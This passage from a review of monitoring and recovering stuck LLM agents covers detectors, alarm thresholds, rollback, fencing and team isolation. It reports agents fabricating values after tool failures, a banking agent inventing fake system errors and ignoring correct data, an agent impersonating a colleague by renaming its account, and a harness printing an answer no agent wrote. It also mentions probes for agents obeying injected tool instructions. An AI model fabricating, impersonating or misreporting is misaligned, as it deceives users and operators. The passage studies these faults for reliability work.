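Simple detection may be enough for an agent that runs for hours. The repeat count reacted less than 200 tokens after the typical loop began, which wastes few tokens compared with a loop that runs to the limit. Its weakness was that it missed some loops, including 19% of those on Llama. A warning is more useful when the harness can steer the model away from a loop before it starts, which De Negri and colleagues have not yet tried.

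### Probes that stop doomed runs early

Other researchers use probes to stop whole runs that are likely to fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a probe after each of an agent's first six rounds and stopped the run if it scored above the threshold on any of the probes. They tested this with three small models in a crafting game and a simulated online shop.

Each threshold must stop very few successful runs, because a successful run has to pass all six probes. Two probes that each let through 98% of successful runs will together let through 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers therefore searched for a combination of thresholds that let a chosen share of successful runs pass all six.

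With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, token savings ranged from 24.7% to 60.2%. With a 95% target, the highest saving was 45%. But a 90% target means losing about one in ten runs that would have succeeded.

The probes may have recognized hard tasks instead of failing runs. Ruan and colleagues tested them on tasks they had not been trained on, but a probe can learn what hard tasks have in common. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, probes on two other models had average AUROCs of only 0.509 and 0.513. The two studies used different models and tasks, so Ruan and colleagues' result may have a different cause. Stopping work on tasks that are too hard would still save tokens, but an operator shouldn't take the alarm as evidence that the agent has become stuck.

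Khan and Khan trained a probe to detect looping, drifting and stuck reasoning as a single category, which is closer to a zombie agent. Its AUROC was 0.840, but they had only 35 examples, with approximate labels. Acting on a monitor's alarms helped most on open-ended and loop-prone tasks, but sometimes worsened results on structured tasks. An operator who rents a model usually can't use probes.

### Choosing a threshold

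A threshold has to be set for the unit that an operator cares about, usually a whole run. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check and the errors are independent, a healthy run with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Dubey avoids this problem by setting the threshold from the highest score in each healthy run. An operator can do the same:

1. Collect healthy runs from the agent as it will be used, including long ones.
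2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these runs goes above it.
4. Measure the false-alarm rate on other healthy runs before relying on it.

A small sample makes the third step unreliable. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent healthy cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. With 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score among them. If the true rate were above 5%, the chance that none of the 59 exceeded the threshold would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 healthy cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the rule was to set no threshold.

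The same calculation applies to good runs that a monitor must not stop. To be 95% confident of keeping at least 99% of them, Ruan and colleagues need 299 successful test runs with no mistaken stops.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still have no practical threshold that works. Gao tested whether probes could predict that an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. These cases generally scored higher than the healthy attempts, but a few healthy attempts scored higher still, and the threshold had to be above those.

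Two other monitors in the same test had thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, but their rates on new cases were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao considers the test too small for firm conclusions, but it still shows why the fourth step is needed, since a threshold that fits one set of runs may not fit the next.

### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor with a modest false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if zombie agents are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are zombies. With the rates Dubey measured at the lower temperature, the statistical monitor would detect 54% of the 20 zombies, or about 11, and flag 17% of the 980 healthy runs, or about 167. Only about 6% of its 178 alarms would be real, and it would miss nine zombies.

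The total and coverage checks caught 96% of failures in the same data and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. That doesn't mean their false-alarm rate is zero. The highest rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)⁶³ = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/63), or about 4.6%. At that rate, the checks would raise about 45 false alarms in the 980 healthy runs.

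| Method | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 11 | 167 | 6% |
| Both checks, if they never raise false alarms | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Both checks, at the upper bound | 19 | 45 | 30% |

More healthy runs would narrow this range. The check on the shape of tool results raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, so the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.16%, or fewer than two false alarms per 980 runs.

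These examples illustrate the arithmetic but don't predict how many zombies an operator would catch. The figure of 20 zombies is invented, and Dubey's rates come from a broader class of failures that includes wrong totals and skipped lookups. Most of those agents were not stuck for long, and some made a single mistake. The monitor might detect zombies at a higher rate than Dubey's because it has more time to catch them, while the checks might detect them at a lower rate because a zombie may never state a total.

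The share of real alarms also depends heavily on how common zombies are. If 200 of the 1,000 runs were zombies, the same monitor would raise about 108 real alarms and 136 false ones. An operator could therefore increase that share by using the monitor only on the kinds of work where agents often get stuck.

A second method could also check each alarm. The judge model Dubey tested caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. If its errors were independent of the monitor's, it would confirm about 6 of the 11 real alarms and 8 of the 167 false ones. The operator would have far fewer alarms to read but would miss about 14 of the 20 zombies. In Dubey's simulation, which used the judge's measured rates, calling the judge only when the monitor flagged a possible failure took about 6% as many calls as judging every step and caught 43% as many failures.

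### What one system's checks caught

Few operators publish how well their checks work. Wu did so for the personal-assistant system that once reported a false "platform crisis". It had 4,286 software tests and 827 checks on its rules and settings. Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and asked whether the checks on rules and settings could have caught each one in advance, and whether the checks added afterwards would catch it if it happened again.

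| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Fully prevented in advance | 0 of 15 |
| Partial warning in advance | 2 of 15 |
| Blocked from recurring, at least in part | 13 of 15 |

In 12 of the 15 cases, the checks missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for that kind of fault. Wu concludes that such checks mainly stop old failures from coming back. People were the first to notice roughly 70% of incidents, usually because a message looked wrong or never arrived. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the system's output as a user would.

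The zero partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents. Faults that a check caught in time never became silent incidents, so they couldn't appear in the list. The result shows how much can get past many checks, but not that the checks were useless.

For months, 67 of the checks were counted as passed without testing anything. The program that ran the checks looked for each one's code under one name, but these 67 stored it under another, so it found nothing to run. The summary also counted only checks that had failed, so it ignored those that had crashed and reported no problems.

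Tools for investigating a fault can mislead in the same way. While Wu was investigating backups that had silently failed for 60 days, the operating system blocked some of the diagnostic programs. They returned nothing, and the system recorded this as a normal result. A detector should therefore report "could not check" separately from "found nothing".

### Causing the fault on purpose

Wu found the 67 empty checks by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to protect. The check still passed, so it could not have been working. For every new check, Wu now causes the fault, confirms that the alarm goes off, and undoes the fault. This method also exposed checks that searched the code for a certain line and found it in their own text.

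The same test works for a zombie detector. An operator can run it on a copy of the agent that can't send real messages or spend real money:

| Fault to cause | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A tool returns the same error every time | The rule for repeated calls raises an alarm |
| A tool call never returns | The agent is marked as stalled |
| An error page replaces a tool's result | The check on result shape raises an alarm |
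| Someone changes a figure in the final answer | The check on totals raises an alarm |
| Someone stops the detector itself | A separate program reports that it is missing |

The last row comes from another of Wu's incidents, in which a monitoring program stopped running and nobody noticed for seven days. A separate job in Wu's system now checks whether the monitor is still updating a file.

The test should also include healthy work that looks suspicious, such as reading a long file page by page or waiting for a slow job, because a detector that raises an alarm on everything would pass every row of the table.

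Past incidents are a good source of faults to plant. Wu ran 16 such tests, ten based on earlier incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The system failed some at first and passed all 16 only after Wu added more checks.

Tests on planted faults can still overstate how well a detector works, because people plant the faults they have already thought of. Dubey's monitor detected many planted loops and changes of goal, but on the 30 runs without planted faults, it ranked the 11 failures no higher than the healthy runs. It caught one of three invented counts. Even after Dubey recalibrated it on healthy runs at the same temperature, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

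## Stopping, repairing and readmitting a flagged agent

Once a detector flags an agent, the operator or a rule in the harness determines how far to intervene. The smallest intervention adds a few words to the context, and the largest abandons the run and its work.

| Response | What the harness does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Adds a message about the problem | The alarm is weak and the agent could fix the fault itself |
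| Pause | Stops new model and tool calls but keeps the run | Someone can look soon, or an outage may clear |
| Rollback | Returns the agent to its last sound step | The fault began at a known step and the earlier plan was sound |
| Restart | Begins the task again with a clean context | The agent's own history keeps it stuck |
| Isolation | Keeps the agent away from ordinary work and from other agents | The agent belongs to a team and may recover |
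| Termination | Ends the run for good | Repairs have failed, or carrying on could do harm |

A harness can try these in order, but some alarms justify skipping ahead. If an agent keeps sending a customer the same email, the harness should pause the agent before trying anything else.

### When stopping pays

Suppose that stopping a run saves $40 of waste if the alarm is right and loses $15 of progress if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the alarm is right, the average gain from stopping, in dollars, is

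40p − 15(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above 15/55, or about 27%. The earlier example of 20 zombies in 1,000 runs shows how much the quality of the alarm matters:

| Alarm | Chance that it is right | Average result of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 6% | Loses $11.60 |
| Total and coverage checks, at the upper bound for false alarms | 30% | Gains $1.33 |
| Statistical monitor, confirmed by a judge model | 43% | Gains $8.57 |

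A weak alarm is therefore better used to trigger a second check than to stop a run. Stopping all 178 runs that the monitor flagged would lose $2,065. Stopping only the 14 that the judge confirmed would gain $120, so the second check pays for itself if it costs less than about 67 cents per alarm. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the monitor's.

As an agent nears its spending limit, stopping it prevents less waste and, unless the harness saves its work, risks losing more progress. If saved work cut the cost of a wrong stop from $15 to $2, stopping would save money on average if the alarm had more than a 5% chance of being right, and even the monitor's alarms would meet that threshold.

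### Reminders and pauses

A reminder costs little and leaves the agent's work intact. In the DNA-sequencing system described earlier, 12 of 14 reminders ended the loop.

The content of a reminder can make a large difference. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents partway through planning tasks, after each had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point. The models got 66% of the next few entries right when given a note that named the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when given an equally long note that contained no help. In a separate test, a note that pointed out the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect.

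An operator often doesn't know the correct value, but may know that a tool failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. That sentence was a precaution rather than a response to an alarm, but an operator could use the same idea in a reminder, telling the agent that the tool failed and that it may report the failure.

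A pause stops the spending at once and leaves every other response available. It also gives a temporary problem, such as a rate limit, time to clear. The risk is that the agent may repeat work it has already done when the run resumes.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five toolkits for building agents and found that no two followed the same rules for resuming a run. LangGraph repeated completed work after the operating system killed the process, but not after a deliberate pause. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, nearly all of them carried out the action that had been waiting for approval. An operator can test for repeated actions with a harmless one that adds a line to a file. The file should still contain only one line after the operator pauses, kills and resumes the run.

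### Rolling back to a sound step

Dubey tested rollback on the agents that looked up figures and reported a total. The experiment used 55 failed runs and worked as follows:

1. The program returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts.
2. It added one of several messages, or none.
3. The model continued from there with new calls.
4. A program graded the result against an answer key that the agent never saw.

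| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just another try | 16% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check raised success across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them.

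After correction for multiple comparisons, naming the check was the only message that clearly worked better than another try. Its lead over supplying values was about five runs, and Dubey did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. Still, 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total, and they did not lead to more recoveries. Knowing where to look seems to have helped the agents more than being given the answer.

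Pakhomov and colleagues found the opposite. Their note helped only when it included the correct value. The results may differ because Dubey's agents often already had the right figures and only had to add them again, while the agents in the planning tasks had to search for each value within a limited number of steps.

The 45% figure is weak evidence about loops, because most of these failures were wrong totals or skipped lookups. In a separate test with 25 planted faults, retrying fixed only changes of goal, and it fixed four of the five. When a tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again. For loops, the benefit came from stopping at step 10 instead of step 30.

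Rollback also fails if the last step that looks sound already contains the fault. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the fault typically entered about 18% of the way through. They judged that returning the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it after a rollback. In the other four, bad information had already reached the agents' shared records.

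These are judgments about what would have worked, since nobody reran the agents. Claude made them by following a written protocol, and no person has yet checked a sample.

### Why correction in place can fail

Telling an agent that it is wrong leaves the wrong text in its context. In 34 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a sign of trouble was followed by a response, usually a new plan or another attempt. None fully removed the bad information, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agent tried something else but kept relying on the mistaken assumption that had caused the loop, so it soon began looping in another way.

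Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) found a more extreme case in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, which began with a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. When a user threatened that the connection would die, the agent answered with fake software error messages three times in a row, then responded normally again once the user changed the subject.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o rules that conflicted on purpose. The agent had to help customers with their bills, but it had no billing data and could not step out of its role. It began to blame faults that did not exist, such as a slow transfer between two computer systems that its instructions never mentioned. At different points in six conversations, the researchers supplied the customer's real balance and next payment:

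| Pressure from the rules | Invented replies before the data | What the agent did with the data | Invented replies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0 | Used it | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | Acknowledged it but still blamed the system | 2 |
| Medium | 3 | Ignored it | 5 |
| Medium | 6 | Ignored it | 8 |
| High | 2 | Ignored it | 12 |
| High | 5 | Ignored it | 14 |

The data helped only when it arrived before the agent had invented anything. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that using it later would have required the agent to admit that its earlier replies were false.

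This is weak evidence for a general rule. Each row is a single conversation with one older model, and the high-pressure instructions forbade the agent to retract earlier claims. Conversations with more invented replies were also usually longer by the time the data arrived, so length alone might explain part of the pattern. The note in the planning tasks shows that correcting an agent in place can work, at least for a single mistake. That note identified the wrong action, whereas the banking agent received only the correct figures.

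A false statement can also outlast the context if it gets into a summary or the agent's notes. Agents that write down lessons after a failed attempt can store a false account of the task and follow it next time, even though each new attempt starts with the correct instructions. *Always-On Agents* points out that cleaning up the current prompt doesn't repair a record already in lasting memory.

### Restarting with a clean context

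A restart replaces the agent with a new copy of the same model, without the text that was keeping it stuck. This suits repetition loops and agents that treat their own mistakes as evidence. However, it also loses work and anything the agent had learned but not recorded elsewhere.

The new agent's context is clean only if everything it loads is clean. A note in a control file silenced Wu's assistant for 13 hours, and a restart alone would probably not have helped, because the file would still have been there. Before restarting, an operator should check saved notes, summaries and memory, and leave out any that came from the faulty stretch.

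The new agent also needs to know what the old one did. Removing the old agent's mistakes from the history can do harm if their effects remain. In another version of the planning experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the plan still contained the wrong one. The next model got 44% of the following entries right, compared with 50% when it read the original history.

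A second experiment varied both the history and the facts. An agent had just written to a database, and the researchers changed whether the write had taken effect and whether the history reported success or failure:

| | History reports failure | History reports success |
|---|---|---|
| The write had not taken effect | 45% of tasks completed | 28% |
| The write had taken effect | 38% | 49% |

The next model did better in both cases when the history was true. These tests changed one entry at a time, so they don't show how well restarting with no history would work. They do support giving the next model a handover note that lists finished work, uncorrected errors and remaining work. The harness should take these facts from its own records and from the files or accounts themselves, since the old agent's summary may contain the fault.

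### Before a replacement starts

An agent that has gone silent may only be slow. If the harness gives its task to a replacement, the old agent may wake up and overwrite the new one's work. Distributed systems prevent this with fencing, which takes away the old worker's right to write:

1. The harness gives each task an ownership number, say 7, and attaches it to everything the agent writes.
2. Before it reassigns the task, the harness raises the number to 8 at the place where writes take effect.
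3. The replacement's writes carry the number 8.
4. If a late write arrives with the number 7, the target rejects it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the harness can't just check the number before it sends a request, because a request the old agent sent while it still owned the task may arrive after the handover. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) places the check at the last trusted point before a request takes effect. Outside services such as banks and email providers won't know about these numbers, so for them that point is usually a gateway that the operator controls. The operator should also withdraw any passwords or keys that would let the old agent bypass the gateway.

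Fencing can't undo a request that has already gone through, so the harness must also find out which actions took effect. In one recorded run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name.

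A larger concern is that an agent may repeat an action that costs money after it is rolled back. Many services reject a duplicate request if it carries the same reference number as the first. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) shows that this protection can fail after a rollback, because the model writes the request again and may generate a new reference number. The agent repeated an action that had already taken effect in all ten trials with a rollback, and in none of the ten trials without one.

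The harness can avoid this by creating the reference number itself from something that won't change, such as the invoice number. The reference number shouldn't include the agent's name or the time, because both may differ for a replacement agent. Zheng and colleagues propose a program that compares each new request with a log of earlier actions and returns the old result if the two mean the same thing, but they have not yet built and tested it.

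The replacement should also check whether an action has already taken effect before repeating it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this with simulated tools that sometimes completed an action but reported a timeout. At the highest fault level, agents that retried without checking caused duplicate effects in 72% of runs on a customer-account task, compared with 20% for agents that checked first. An invoice task gave a similar result, with checking reducing the rate from 76% to 20%, though there were only 25 runs per setting.

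Their check has three possible answers: done, not done and unknown. The harness tries again only if the answer is "not done". If it is "unknown", the harness waits and checks again, because some systems take time to show a change. The check also has to cover the whole result. For example, an invoice record may exist but lack its amount, and the replacement then has to finish that record instead of creating another.

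### Isolation and readmission in agent teams

In a team, a degraded agent can spoil other agents' work as well as its own. Isolating the agent protects the others' work and leaves the agent available for testing.

Chen and colleagues built isolation into MeshHeal, a system in which agents pass tasks to one another without a central manager. It reviews every piece of work before anyone uses it:

1. Another agent with the right skill scores the work three times, from 0 to 1, and the system takes the middle score.
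2. If the score is low or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers score the work, compare their reasons and score it again.
3. If their average is 0.40 or lower, the reviewers write a replacement.

MeshHeal also compares each agent's scores over many tasks with those of healthy agents doing the same kind of work. If an agent has a lasting shortfall, MeshHeal puts it on watch, and two reviewers check everything it produces. If the agent has a larger shortfall twice in a row, MeshHeal isolates it. After every ten tasks, an isolated agent becomes eligible for a test on a real task. If its scores improve enough, it goes back on watch and then returns to normal work.

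In the main experiment, two of six agents switched to a much weaker model halfway through. MeshHeal then answered 83.9% of questions correctly, using 51,000 tokens per task. The best competing system, Symphony, makes several plans in parallel and takes a vote. It reached 80.7% with 115,000 tokens.

In another experiment, MeshHeal isolated the two agents after an average of 8 and 12 tasks. The researchers later gave the agents their original model back, and MeshHeal kept them out until they recovered. They returned to normal work about 45 tasks after getting the model back, which was long enough for about four tests.

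Comparing agents with their peers helped avoid false alarms. With one pair of models, a fixed score limit isolated all four healthy agents and a cumulative sum isolated two of them, while the peer comparison isolated none. But the method needs healthy agents that do the same kind of work, so it can't help someone who runs a single agent, and it would probably miss a fault that affects the whole team at once.

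AgentRevive, by Zhang and colleagues, manages agents over the rounds of a discussion. It estimates the risk that an agent is making things up and marks the agent as active, on standby or terminated.

| | MeshHeal | AgentRevive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reviewers' scores, compared with those of healthy peers | Estimated risk of hallucination |
| Between normal work and removal | The agent works under closer review, then only on tests | The agent stays on standby for later rounds |
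| Permanent removal | No | Yes, for terminated agents |

Both designs assume that a degraded agent may recover. Zhang and colleagues argue that removing agents too readily discards some whose problem is temporary, such as a gap in knowledge that a later round could fill. They report that their method gets better results than strong competing methods and uses fewer tokens.

Neither design shows that a zombie agent will recover if left alone. The MeshHeal experiments show that the system can detect a recovery, but the agents in those experiments recovered only because the researchers restored their models.

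### The case for removing agents outright

A degraded agent is usually easy to replace because the operator can start another copy of the same model. Only the old agent's context and memory are unique to it, and if those keep it stuck, holding it in reserve preserves the faulty part. Each recovery test also uses reviewers' tokens, and readmitting an agent too early puts bad text back into the team's shared work.

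Removal makes less sense when the cause lies outside the agent. If a tool is broken or the provider has switched to a weaker model, as in the MeshHeal tests, a new copy will have the same problem, so it is better to wait and test again. Removal can also discard good work after a false alarm, or when the agent's context contains findings that nobody has saved.

The argument for removal is strong for zombie agents in particular, because their own history is so often part of the fault. An operator can save the record for later study, fence off the old agent and start a fresh one with a checked handover note. MeshHeal's comparisons did not include a team that did this, so its experiments can't show which approach works better.

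If a replacement agent gets stuck in the same way, the cause is probably the task, the tools or the model, and a third agent is unlikely to do better. The harness should then end the run and pass the task to a person.

It should also report plainly that there is no result. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 recorded runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that answers questions using the web and files. An error from the model provider's content filter ended 26 of them, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written.
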